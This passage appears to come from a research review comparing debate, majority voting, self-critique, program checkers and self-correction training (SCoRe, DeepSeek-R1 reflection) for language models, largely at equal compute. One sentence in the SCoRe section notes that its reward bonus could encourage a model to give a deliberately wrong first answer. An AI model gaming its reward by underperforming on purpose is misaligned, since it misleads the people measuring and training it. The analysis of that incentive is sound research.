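The urn model includes no pressure to agree, but real copies may give in to a majority. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with ten copies of a small model. The copies answered, then revised their answers over three rounds before a final vote. In the debate, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In isolated revision, each read only its own previous answer. A third group read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt alone changed the results.

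GSM-Hard is GSM8K with large, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard consists of five difficult subjects from MMLU. The last column is calculated from the token counts.

| Model and benchmark | Debate | Isolated revision | Unrelated arguments | Debate's tokens relative to isolated revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 3.4 times |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 2.2 times |
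| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 3.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 2.8 times |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 2.2 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 2.7 times |

Debate scored lower than isolated revision in all six rows, though the differences for Llama were not significant. Qwen did better after reading arguments about other problems than after reading arguments about the problem it was solving. The unrelated arguments may have helped a little by showing useful arithmetic or a clear format, but the relevant ones should have helped in the same way.

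Debate made Qwen's copies agree more without making them more accurate. On MMLU-Hard, 90.1 per cent of them gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7 per cent after isolated revision. On GSM-Hard, the copies adopted the previous round's most common answer almost as often when they read two others (69.4 per cent of the time) as when they read nine (73.4 per cent). The GSM-Hard rates include some agreement that the copies would have reached alone, so the MMLU-Hard comparison with isolated revision is better evidence of peer influence.

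Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard had a different cause. Its copies gave up 70.0 per cent of their right answers and corrected only 10.7 per cent of their wrong ones, but they agreed less after debate than after isolated revision. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the long prompt disrupted the model's reasoning. Isolated revision also ended in a vote among ten copies, so the experiment shows that discussion added nothing to a vote. It does not show how either method compares with fresh samples using the same amount of compute, which is an important gap.

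Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, examined 100 failed debates by hand and found that the copies had reinforced one another's mistakes in 65. In another 17, a copy gave the right answer at some point, but it was not chosen as the final answer.

Debate may hurt weaker models more. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) also compared votes before and after debate. On MMLU, debate among three copies of the same model lowered Mistral 7B's score by 9.2 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 3.8, but raised GPT-4o-mini's by 0.8. On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered all three scores, again Mistral's most and GPT-4o-mini's least. The pattern did not hold on GSM8K, where Mistral gained 2.8 points and Llama lost 3.4.

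### One long call with the same budget

A single call could also use the whole budget to think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one call with several multi-agent designs with the same total budget of reasoning tokens. The questions required combining several facts, such as finding a person's employer and then that employer's founding date. In the debate, two copies answered the question and criticised each other's answers, and another call wrote the final answer. The table averages results for four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two benchmarks.

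| Reasoning tokens allowed | One call | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, neither a single call nor debate had room for much reasoning. The single call led by 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.6 at 10,000. By then it had stopped improving, while the debaters, who had to split the budget, were still improving. Debate was the most consistent of the five multi-agent designs.

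The token allowance was a maximum, and a single call often stopped well before reaching it, which matters most for Gemini. With up to 5,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the harder benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9 per cent with one call and 47.0 with debate. Telling the model to consider several interpretations before answering raised the single-call score to 45.5, so most of debate's lead there came from getting the model to think more.

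Tran and Kiela also argue from information theory that a single call should have the advantage. The copies write their messages from text that a single call could read in full. Those messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any, so an ideal reader of the full text would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. But models are not ideal readers. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that chain-of-thought prompting can never help, since a model writes its chain of thought from the question alone. Tran and Kiela accept that the advantage depends on how well a model uses its input. When they replaced 70 per cent of the input tokens with random ones, a team that worked through the question in steps beat the single call.

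### Results in favour of discussion

Wunderlich and colleagues make the strongest case for discussion when methods use equal amounts of computation. They tested 34 configurations of voting, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents, using up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. The main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions.

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy | Errors removed |
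|---|---|---|---|
| One chain-of-thought answer | 1 call | 64.3% | – |
| Vote | 10 samples | 68.7% | 12% |
| Debate | 4 copies, 2 rounds | 70.0% | 16% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 calls per layer, 4 layers | 71.4% | 20% |

Debate beats the vote by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beats it by 2.7. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so neither lead is convincing on its own. The choice of configuration also favours debate and mixture-of-agents, which each have two settings to vary, while a vote has only one, the number of samples. The extra setting gives them more chances of a lucky best score on the same 1,000 questions.

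Mixture-of-agents has a stronger case than these margins suggest, because many of its configurations beat votes that used similar compute, and it also did well on BBH, the older, easier benchmark that BBEH is based on. The evidence for debate is weaker. Its best scores always came with two rounds, and on MMLU-Pro, adding rounds either lowered accuracy or made no clear difference, while adding copies helped up to four. Li and colleagues also found that extra copies generally helped and extra rounds did not, but extra copies would improve a plain vote too.

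Li and colleagues compared a vote over five samples with two rounds of debate among three copies. On average, debate scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher on four of the five models they tested with text, and 0.2 points lower on the fifth. They did not equalize token use, and debate used many more tokens. The next table, calculated from their scores, shows where debate's lead came from. MedQA and MedMCQA are medical exams, MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

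| Benchmark | Debate's average lead over the vote, in points | Models on which debate led |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | +2.3 | 5 of 5 |
| MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 4 of 5 |
| MMLU | +1.1 | 5 of 5 |
| MedMCQA | +0.7 | 3 of 5 |
| GSM-Hard | +0.5 | 4 of 5 |
| MATH | −0.3 | 2 of 5 |
| GPQA | −2.2 | 0 of 5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that debate helps most on reasoning, but they base this on a comparison with a single answer. On MATH, for example, debate raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 79.8 to 84.2 per cent, but a vote raised it to 82.8. Debate's clearest leads over the vote were on exams that test broad knowledge.

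Debate beat the vote on image questions for all five models, by 2.1 to 5.2 points. The vote was at a disadvantage because it used step-by-step prompts, which often lower scores on these questions. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, such a prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 45.4 to 26.0 per cent before any voting.

Liang and colleagues' debate method, which gives the copies opposed roles, came last on all five text models, scoring 1.7 to 12.9 points below a single direct answer. Forcing one copy to disagree guarantees an objection even when the first answer is right.

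### Does it help to mix different models?

Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so debate between different models might help more. Du and colleagues tested this on 20 word problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Bard, an early Google model, solved 11, but they solved 17 when they debated each other. Zhang and colleagues generated each debate response with a model picked at random from a pool, which improved every debate method they tested.

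A mixed group should have to beat its best member, since adding a stronger model to a weak group will almost always help. The evidence that mixed groups do this is weak. In *M3MAD-Bench*, mixed groups using Du and colleagues' method averaged 72.9 per cent on three text benchmarks, the same as the best group of identical models and far above the worst, at 63.6. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, a group of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B rose from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent on MMLU after debating, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6. No mixed group clearly beat GPT-4o-mini alone on any of the three benchmarks in those tests.

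Weak answers can lower a strong model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro by itself, but only 52.9 when Wunderlich and colleagues had it merge answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. When the small model merged the large one's answers, the score was 69.6. Mixing models therefore seems most promising when they are about equally good and make different mistakes. Mixing cannot explain the gains that Wunderlich and colleagues report for debate and mixture-of-agents, because their main experiment used one model in every role.

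### Why the results differ

Model size explains some of the disagreement. The strongest result in favour of debate comes from a model with 70 billion parameters, while the worst failures involve models with 7 or 8 billion. These smaller models easily lose right answers when they read long prompts. But even the same small model can give different results: debate with Llama 3.1 8B did worse than a vote in Choi and colleagues' tests and 1.3 points better than one in *M3MAD-Bench*.

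Whether debate beats a vote also depends on the task. Voting is especially strong on arithmetic, which leaves debate little to add. On an exam question, a copy may recognise a relevant fact that it had failed to recall when another copy states it, which could explain debate's lead on MedQA and MMLU-Pro. But the task doesn't reliably predict the result. On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered the score of all ten groups that Wynn and colleagues tested, while in Choi and colleagues' experiment Qwen2.5-7B scored up to 2.7 points higher with debate than with a vote.

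Which method does best also depends on the budget. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the budget is enough for no more than about three answers. Their vote stopped improving at around ten samples, so other methods could overtake it at larger budgets. Comparing debate with a vote over only three answers also favors debate, because the vote would still improve with more samples.

"Equal compute" can mean, among other things, equal token counts or equal running time. Debate makes a model read far more text than it writes, so its total token count is high. Wunderlich and colleagues instead estimated running time on a particular set of chips, which process a prompt's tokens together but write the answer one token at a time. By their formulas, writing one token takes about as long as reading 12 or 13. Applied to Qwen's token counts on GSM-Hard in *The Cost of Consensus*, that rate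 implies that debate would take about 1.4 times as long as isolated revision, although it uses 3.4 times as many tokens. A debate can therefore match a vote on running time while using many more tokens.

It is unclear how much of this applies to reasoning models, which may already compare several approaches within one answer. Wunderlich and colleagues left them out. Tran and Kiela included some but did not test a majority vote.

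## What does a better checker add?

Copies of a model can exchange answers and vote on them, but everything they exchange comes from the same model, while a checker may have another source of information. A program that tests an answer against the rules of the problem gives the same verdict whichever model wrote the answer. A second call to the same model may repeat the mistake it was meant to catch. The table lists checkers from most to least independent of the answering model.

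| Checker | Basis of the verdict | How a wrong answer gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Sound program or proof checker | The rules of the problem | Only if someone stated the problem wrongly |
| Partial tests | Results on a few chosen cases | The fault lies in a case that the tests leave out |
| Tools and search | Outside information that the model requests and interprets | The model asks for the wrong thing or misreads the result |
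| Separate call with a marking scheme | A model's reading of the answer against written criteria | The model misses the fault |
| "Are you sure?" | The answering model's second opinion | The model makes the same mistake twice |

### Puzzles that a program can check

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compares two checkers of GPT-4's answers to four kinds of puzzle: a sound program and GPT-4 itself. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24, for example 1 × 1 × 4 × 6. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, the player plans a series of moves to rearrange some blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised, so that one action is called "succumb".

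A short program can check any of these answers without a reference solution. It can therefore stop the loop at the first right answer, as oracle labels do in experiments, but unlike those labels, it is also available in real use.

When the checker rejected an answer, GPT-4 received the feedback along with all its earlier attempts and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In a control condition, the checker still checked each answer, but GPT-4 got only the original question each time, without feedback or its earlier attempts. Each task had 100 problems.

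| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks | Program says only "wrong" | Program gives first error | Asked afresh, up to 15 times | Asked afresh, up to 25 times | Vote over 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% | 4% |

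Accuracy fell on three of the four tasks when GPT-4 was the checker. It rose on all four when the program checked the answers, but simply asking the same question again produced most of that gain. Voting, which is hard to beat on arithmetic, barely helped on these puzzles. GPT-4 seldom solved them, and its correct answers could take many forms, so they rarely won a vote. When a program can check the answer, any critique method should be compared with fresh attempts checked by the same program.

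Fresh attempts also have limits. If the model solved every problem with the same probability p, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For graph colouring, with p = 0.16 and k = 15, the formula gives 93 per cent, but GPT-4 reached only 40 per cent. For Game of 24, it gives 54 per cent, and GPT-4 reached 28 per cent. The formula's estimates are too high because GPT-4 solved some problems easily and others almost never, and a checker can't accept a right answer that the model never writes.

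Stechly and colleagues also measured the accuracy of GPT-4's verdicts. On graph colouring, it accepted 4 per cent of the right answers and 7 per cent of the wrong ones, so an answer it accepted was less likely to be right than one picked at random. Its verdicts were correct 72 per cent of the time, whereas a checker that rejected everything would have been correct 76 per cent of the time. On Blocksworld, the one task where self-critique helped, it accepted 85 per cent of the right plans and 19 per cent of the wrong ones.

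The written critiques also contained errors. On graph colouring, GPT-4 cited links that did not exist. On Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

These results come from a 2023 model, and newer models check such puzzles far better. The models that Stav and colleagues tested in 2026 rarely changed correct answers to wrong ones on satisfiability puzzles, which are also easy to check. The finding about fresh attempts is more likely to hold for newer models, since it concerns what feedback adds once a reliable program has checked the answer.

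### When the details of the feedback matter

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback made little difference, but it made a large difference in Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved 60 per cent of the problems when the program reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87 per cent when it identified the first error. With 25 fresh attempts instead, GPT-4 solved 72 per cent. The same kind of detail did not help in Mystery Blocksworld. The two games have the same logic, so GPT-4 may have been able to use the feedback only when its words made sense.

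Feedback also uses many tokens, because each round resends the history. Over 15 rounds, a model rereads earlier attempts 105 times in total (0 + 1 + … + 14). Fresh attempts don't require rereading, so 25 of them can use fewer tokens than 15 rounds of feedback.

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) repeats the comparison with newer models on the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The models could not write code to search for a solution. A model that failed got three more attempts under each of three conditions:

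- **Repeat.** The model received the last valid board as if it were a new puzzle.
- **Specific feedback.** It also learned why the previous attempt had failed, for example by moving a tile that was not next to the gap.
- **Suggestive feedback.** It also learned how many moves the shortest solution would take.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both reached their best score, 18 per cent, with repetition alone, although Gemini matched it with one combination of prompt and detailed feedback. GPT-5-Thinking improved from 30 to 68 per cent with suggestive feedback and a prompt with worked examples of a simple search, but with ordinary chain-of-thought examples its score fell as the feedback became more detailed. Llama 3.1 8B solved nothing under any condition.

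Repeated attempts in this study gave the model more help than starting over would have, because a program found the last valid board and the model could continue from there. Suggestive feedback also contained more than a verdict, since another program had to solve the puzzle to find the length of the shortest solution. With only 50 puzzles, a score of 18 per cent means nine solved, so small differences between conditions mean little. The rise from 30 to 68 per cent represents 19 more puzzles and is much harder to dismiss. GPT-5-Thinking used an average of about 75,000 tokens and 24 minutes for each puzzle it solved.

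Both studies suggest that how much detailed feedback helps depends on whether the model can act on it. In the 8-puzzle study, the strongest model gained the most from detailed feedback, while the two middling models did just as well with another try without it. If feedback only made up for weakness, one would expect the strongest model to gain the least.

### Checks that cover part of the problem

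Few real tasks have a sound checker. Programmers usually have tests, which catch some faults and miss others. Suppose the tests pass every correct program and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, and a model keeps trying until a program passes. If the model is right 20 per cent of the time, the earlier formula for filtering answers gives a 71 per cent chance that the passing program is correct. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't raise this figure. With the same tests, the figure falls to 17 per cent on harder problems, where the model is right only 2 per cent of the time, and rises to 94 per cent for a model that is right 60 per cent of the time. A better model can therefore get more reliable results from an imperfect checker if its remaining errors are no harder to catch, but Song and colleagues found that they often are harder.

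Tests the model writes itself are weaker still, because the same misunderstanding of the task may affect both the program and the tests. In the Reflexion experiments, 16 per cent of the MBPP programs that passed GPT-4's own tests were wrong. Code repair also needs to be compared with fresh attempts. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, showing small models their faulty program did harm, and adding facts from a failed test run did little more than make up for it.

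Tools such as search engines and calculators supply information, but the model must still interpret it. In CRITIC, a 2023 method, a model uses tools to critique its answers. According to Stechly and colleagues, the CRITIC paper was the first to note that self-critique can lower performance compared with sound verification. Similarly, in the materials science results from *MatSciBench*, running Python code helped more models than self-correction did.

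Schepanowski and Ling show that a perfectly accurate check can fail to help. In their last experiment, a program listed every legal move, the model picked one, and the program updated the board and prompted the model again, for up to 50 moves. This made illegal moves impossible, but no model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every trial, which ended the attempt. The program checked whether a move was legal but did not indicate whether it brought the puzzle closer to a solution. The models also had to plan one move per call, with only the previous move as a record, which may have prevented planning they could have done in a single long answer.

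### Why correct feedback sometimes fails

Feedback doesn't always lead a model to the right answer, even when the feedback is written with access to that answer. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model answered a question, and if it was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, plus the full solution where one existed, and wrote feedback. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The model then tried again, up to ten times. The models tested were three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

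Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score a model would reach if it used all the good feedback. Even the best models stopped 15 to 25 points short of that score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA.

Detailed feedback helped much more here than in most of the puzzles. With it, Llama 4 Maverick ended at 73.3 per cent on AIME, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, it reached 96.5 per cent, a gain of 10.6 points. But the feedback in this study could explain intermediate steps in the solution, so it was closer to tutoring than to checking. A program that reports a broken rule cannot give that kind of help. The study also used the true answer to decide when to stop, so these scores are upper limits that a user could not expect to reach.

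Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, sort the two Claude versions' remaining errors by cause, and its labels matched people's 96 per cent of the time. Between 63 and 100 per cent of the errors on each benchmark were labelled "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model did not apply it. The name seems to fit in some cases. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options that had already been rejected. A program that never repeated a rejected option would get every four-option question right by its fourth attempt.

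In other cases, the model may have been unable to carry out the correction, because a model can receive a correct explanation and still make mistakes in a long calculation. Both Claude models learned to multiply five-digit numbers almost perfectly with feedback, but no model scored above 20 per cent when the problem required the unfamiliar rules of base-16 arithmetic.

Jiang and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its first answer, its likely familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps all failed to predict which errors would persist. Different models got stuck on different questions, which suggests that handing a persistent error to another model might work better than an eleventh round. The researchers also tried sampling 25 answers, discarding any that the model had already tried and picking one of the rest. This improved results on every kind of task, but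 not enough to reach the target.

The Llama models ran at temperature zero, which makes them more likely to repeat an answer. The study did not compare ten rounds of feedback with ten independent attempts, so some of the gain could come from the extra tries. Still, the results cast some doubt on the view that models can correct almost anything once someone has identified the fault. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to a perfect score on RefineBench with such help, but a fix there often means adding a missing point to an essay. Fixing a competition mathematics solution is harder because the model also has to get every later step right.

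### Checking Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

If a mathematical proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can act as a sound checker by verifying each step. Google DeepMind used Lean for algebra and number theory when its systems reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Formal proofs are long and hard for most mathematicians to read. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) instead used a language model to check proofs written in ordinary language, as part of a six-step procedure.

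1. **Solve.** The model writes a proof. The prompt puts rigour above reaching an answer and tells the model to admit if its solution is incomplete.
2. **Improve.** The model reviews its proof and continues working on it.
3. **Verify.** A separate call goes through the proof step by step and writes a report. It must not repair anything. It sorts faults into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the proof doesn't establish it.
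4. **Review the report.** An optional call removes complaints that are not real faults.
5. **Correct.** The model revises the proof using the report, and the procedure returns to step 3.
6. **Accept or reject.** The procedure accepts a proof only if it passes verification five times, and gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

An accepted proof therefore takes at least seven calls, and each round of correction adds two or three.

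With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the underlying model, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. The same models scored far lower in the baseline from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the most promising one for people to grade, which makes this baseline much harder to beat than a single answer. GPT-5 scored 38.1 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6 and Grok-4 21.4.

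However, the comparison does not use equal amounts of computation. Huang and Yang describe running the whole procedure "some number of times" to obtain a correct solution, and each run could include many rounds. The comparison also covers only six problems. The team had used its verifier since well before the competition, so it had time to refine the prompt on other problems.

A second competition provides better evidence. MathArena itself ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang released their code. The pipeline scored 94.5 per cent, which ranked third among 434 human participants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7 per cent and ranked 92nd. The pipeline therefore recovered 87 per cent of the marks that Gemini alone lost. But because the comparison is only with Gemini alone, it doesn't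 show what Gemini could have scored by using the same amount of computation another way.

Checking by a language model worked here, although it had failed on the puzzles given to GPT-4, partly because these models are much stronger and were trained to reason at length. Proofs are also easier to check because they have to set out every step, while a wrong final number gives the checker few clues. The low starting scores mattered too, since the models had few correct proofs to spoil.

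The rule of five passes guards against a checker that misses faults. If the checker overlooks a fatal error 20 per cent of the time, independently in each pass, the error survives all five in only about one in 3,000 flawed proofs. But the rule also makes it harder for sound proofs to get through. A checker that wrongly objects to a sound proof 10 per cent of the time will pass it five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time, so the procedure needs more rounds to answer unjustified objections.

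The five passes are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same model checks the same proof each time. Gemini and Grok also ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes their five checks similar. A proof with a subtle error that the model consistently misses could therefore pass all five. Huang and Yang observed that the verifier rarely missed critical errors and that running it again usually caught any it had missed, but they did not measure how often this happened.

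Some of the gain probably comes from giving the model more tokens to reason with, rather than from checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Huang and Yang say that this is not enough for a typical Olympiad problem, and that the second step effectively gives the model another 32,768. The proofs improved noticeably after this step, before the verifier had read them. A model that can reason for longer in one call would need this step less, but it would still need the verifier if it could not tell a complete proof from one with a hidden gap.

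### Judging research proposals

Some questions have no proof to check and no program to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Each item contains two proposals, and the model must predict which one an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher reported strong confidence and scored the two at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with the chosen preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

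The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent. All the others scored within the range that guessing could produce, with the lowest at about 41. Fable 5 rose from 48 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting to 60 at its highest, but no other model improved consistently with more computation. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the scores are too imprecise to rank the models.

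Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, even when their instructions included a rubric telling raters not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60 per cent, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, far fewer than it would have by guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

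The human figure of 77 per cent describes researchers who had discussed the proposals and felt sure of their judgments, on pairs chosen because the difference seemed large. The models had no such discussion. Discussion did not make researchers agree more overall. They agreed 53 per cent of the time before it, about the same as chance, and 49 per cent afterwards. For judgments held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59 to 68 per cent, so discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were well founded, though the samples were small. The labels also record preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to find out which would have produced better research.

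Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. A self-critique loop built on such judgments would get little useful information from them.

Models do much better at research when experiments can correct them. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI development. A separate coding agent ran each experiment and reported the result, which the model used to plan the next one. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much experimental computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). Anthropic relied on the same kind of feedback when it built automated researchers to fix particular safety failures, choosing problems where a benchmark could show whether a fix worked. The comparison with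 *TASTE* is not exact, because planning experiments on a given problem is a different skill from choosing which problem to work on. But a poor choice of experiment shows up sooner than a poor choice of proposal, which may go unnoticed until someone has spent months on it.

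## What happens when models are trained to check themselves?

A scaffold has to request a check every time it runs. Developers can instead train the model to check its work, either by making it better at using a second call to the model or by making checks part of a single answer. Most of these methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like the high-scoring attempts. Scoring often requires the correct answers, but only during training.

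### Why imitating corrections fails

The obvious approach is to collect successful corrections and train the model to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH before developing their own method, SCoRe. All the examples used the model's own answers. One set contained only exchanges where the second answer corrected the first, and another paired wrong answers with right ones. The fix and break rates below are calculated from the results on 500 problems.

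| Training | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| The same pairs, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

Training on successful corrections alone made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones, perhaps because the answer changed in every example. After training on the paired set plus examples of right answers that stayed right, the model neither corrected any wrong answers nor made any right answers wrong.

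Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. First, the examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, the model can learn to give its best first answer and then barely change it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer also had this problem, because the model gets the same reward for keeping a right answer as for correcting a wrong one.

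### Rewarding improvement between attempts

SCoRe makes revision more rewarding in two stages.

1. **Train the second attempt.** The model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to the original model's. It therefore has to improve mainly by revising better.
2. **Train both attempts.** The model earns a reward for each right answer, plus a bonus if the second improves on the first.

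With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is:

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

If α is 2, the second attempt earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, and −2 for changing a right one to a wrong one. Adding the rewards for both attempts gives 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but only 2 for two right answers. The bonus could encourage a model to get its first answer wrong. On MATH, however, first answers improved by 7.4 points. On HumanEval, they got slightly worse, falling from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent, a difference of two problems out of 164.

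Revising answers lowered the model's MATH score by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 afterwards, which gives the reported 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Most of that improvement comes from the model no longer changing right answers to wrong ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning for a single answer is a more useful comparison. It scored 61.8 per cent with one call, while SCoRe scored 64.4 with two, so training for revision added 2.6 points, or 13 problems. On HumanEval, revision added 12.2 points after SCoRe training, compared with 3.0 before it.

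Kumar and colleagues also compared SCoRe with voting at an equal number of samples. Voting over 32 fresh answers gained 7.4 points over a single answer, while generating 16 answers, revising each one and then voting gained 10.5. Few of the prompted methods have passed a test like this, although the comparison counts only samples, not the extra text the model has to read for each revision.

### How re-checking moved into the working

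SCoRe still needs a second call. Reasoning models can reconsider a step before they finish their first answer, without an instruction to do so. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained while developing DeepSeek-R1 (2025). According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek rewarded the model only for the accuracy and format of its answers. During training, its responses grew longer and more accurate, and it began to reconsider what it had written, often after writing "wait" or "alternatively".

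The training method compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes all the text in the right attempts more likely, including any checks. If attempts with checks are right more often, checking becomes more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer. Checks that contribute nothing also become more likely if they appear in right attempts.

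Models can then learn to check themselves through ordinary imitation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a part added after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, reports that DeepSeek selected good outputs from one stage of training and used them in the next, along with other material. Other developers train smaller models on text written by reasoning models. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training sets. The median example had none in several ordinary sets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets written by reasoning models.

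### Does the re-checking change answers?

A model can write "wait" and then keep the same answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often eight reasoning models changed their answers while working through five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked each place in the working where a possible final answer appeared, and everything after the first one counted as reflection.

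More than 90 per cent of reflections repeated the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures understate how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right. Kang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with a small detector that stopped the model's reasoning at its first answer. The last column is calculated from their results.

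| Problems | Stopped at first answer | Full working | Extra tokens | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 98% | 54% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 40% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 30% | 17% |
| Average of all five sets | 80.9% | 84.7% | 43% | 20% |

Continuing past the first answer removed about a fifth of the errors, which is more than most prompted self-critique achieves. The detector may have stopped some answers too early, which would exaggerate the benefit. The experiment also did not test whether using the extra tokens for a vote would have worked better.

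This study does not count checks made before the first complete answer as reflection, though they may account for much of the models' self-correction. When von Recum and colleagues inserted errors partway through reasoning models' working, the models usually recovered.

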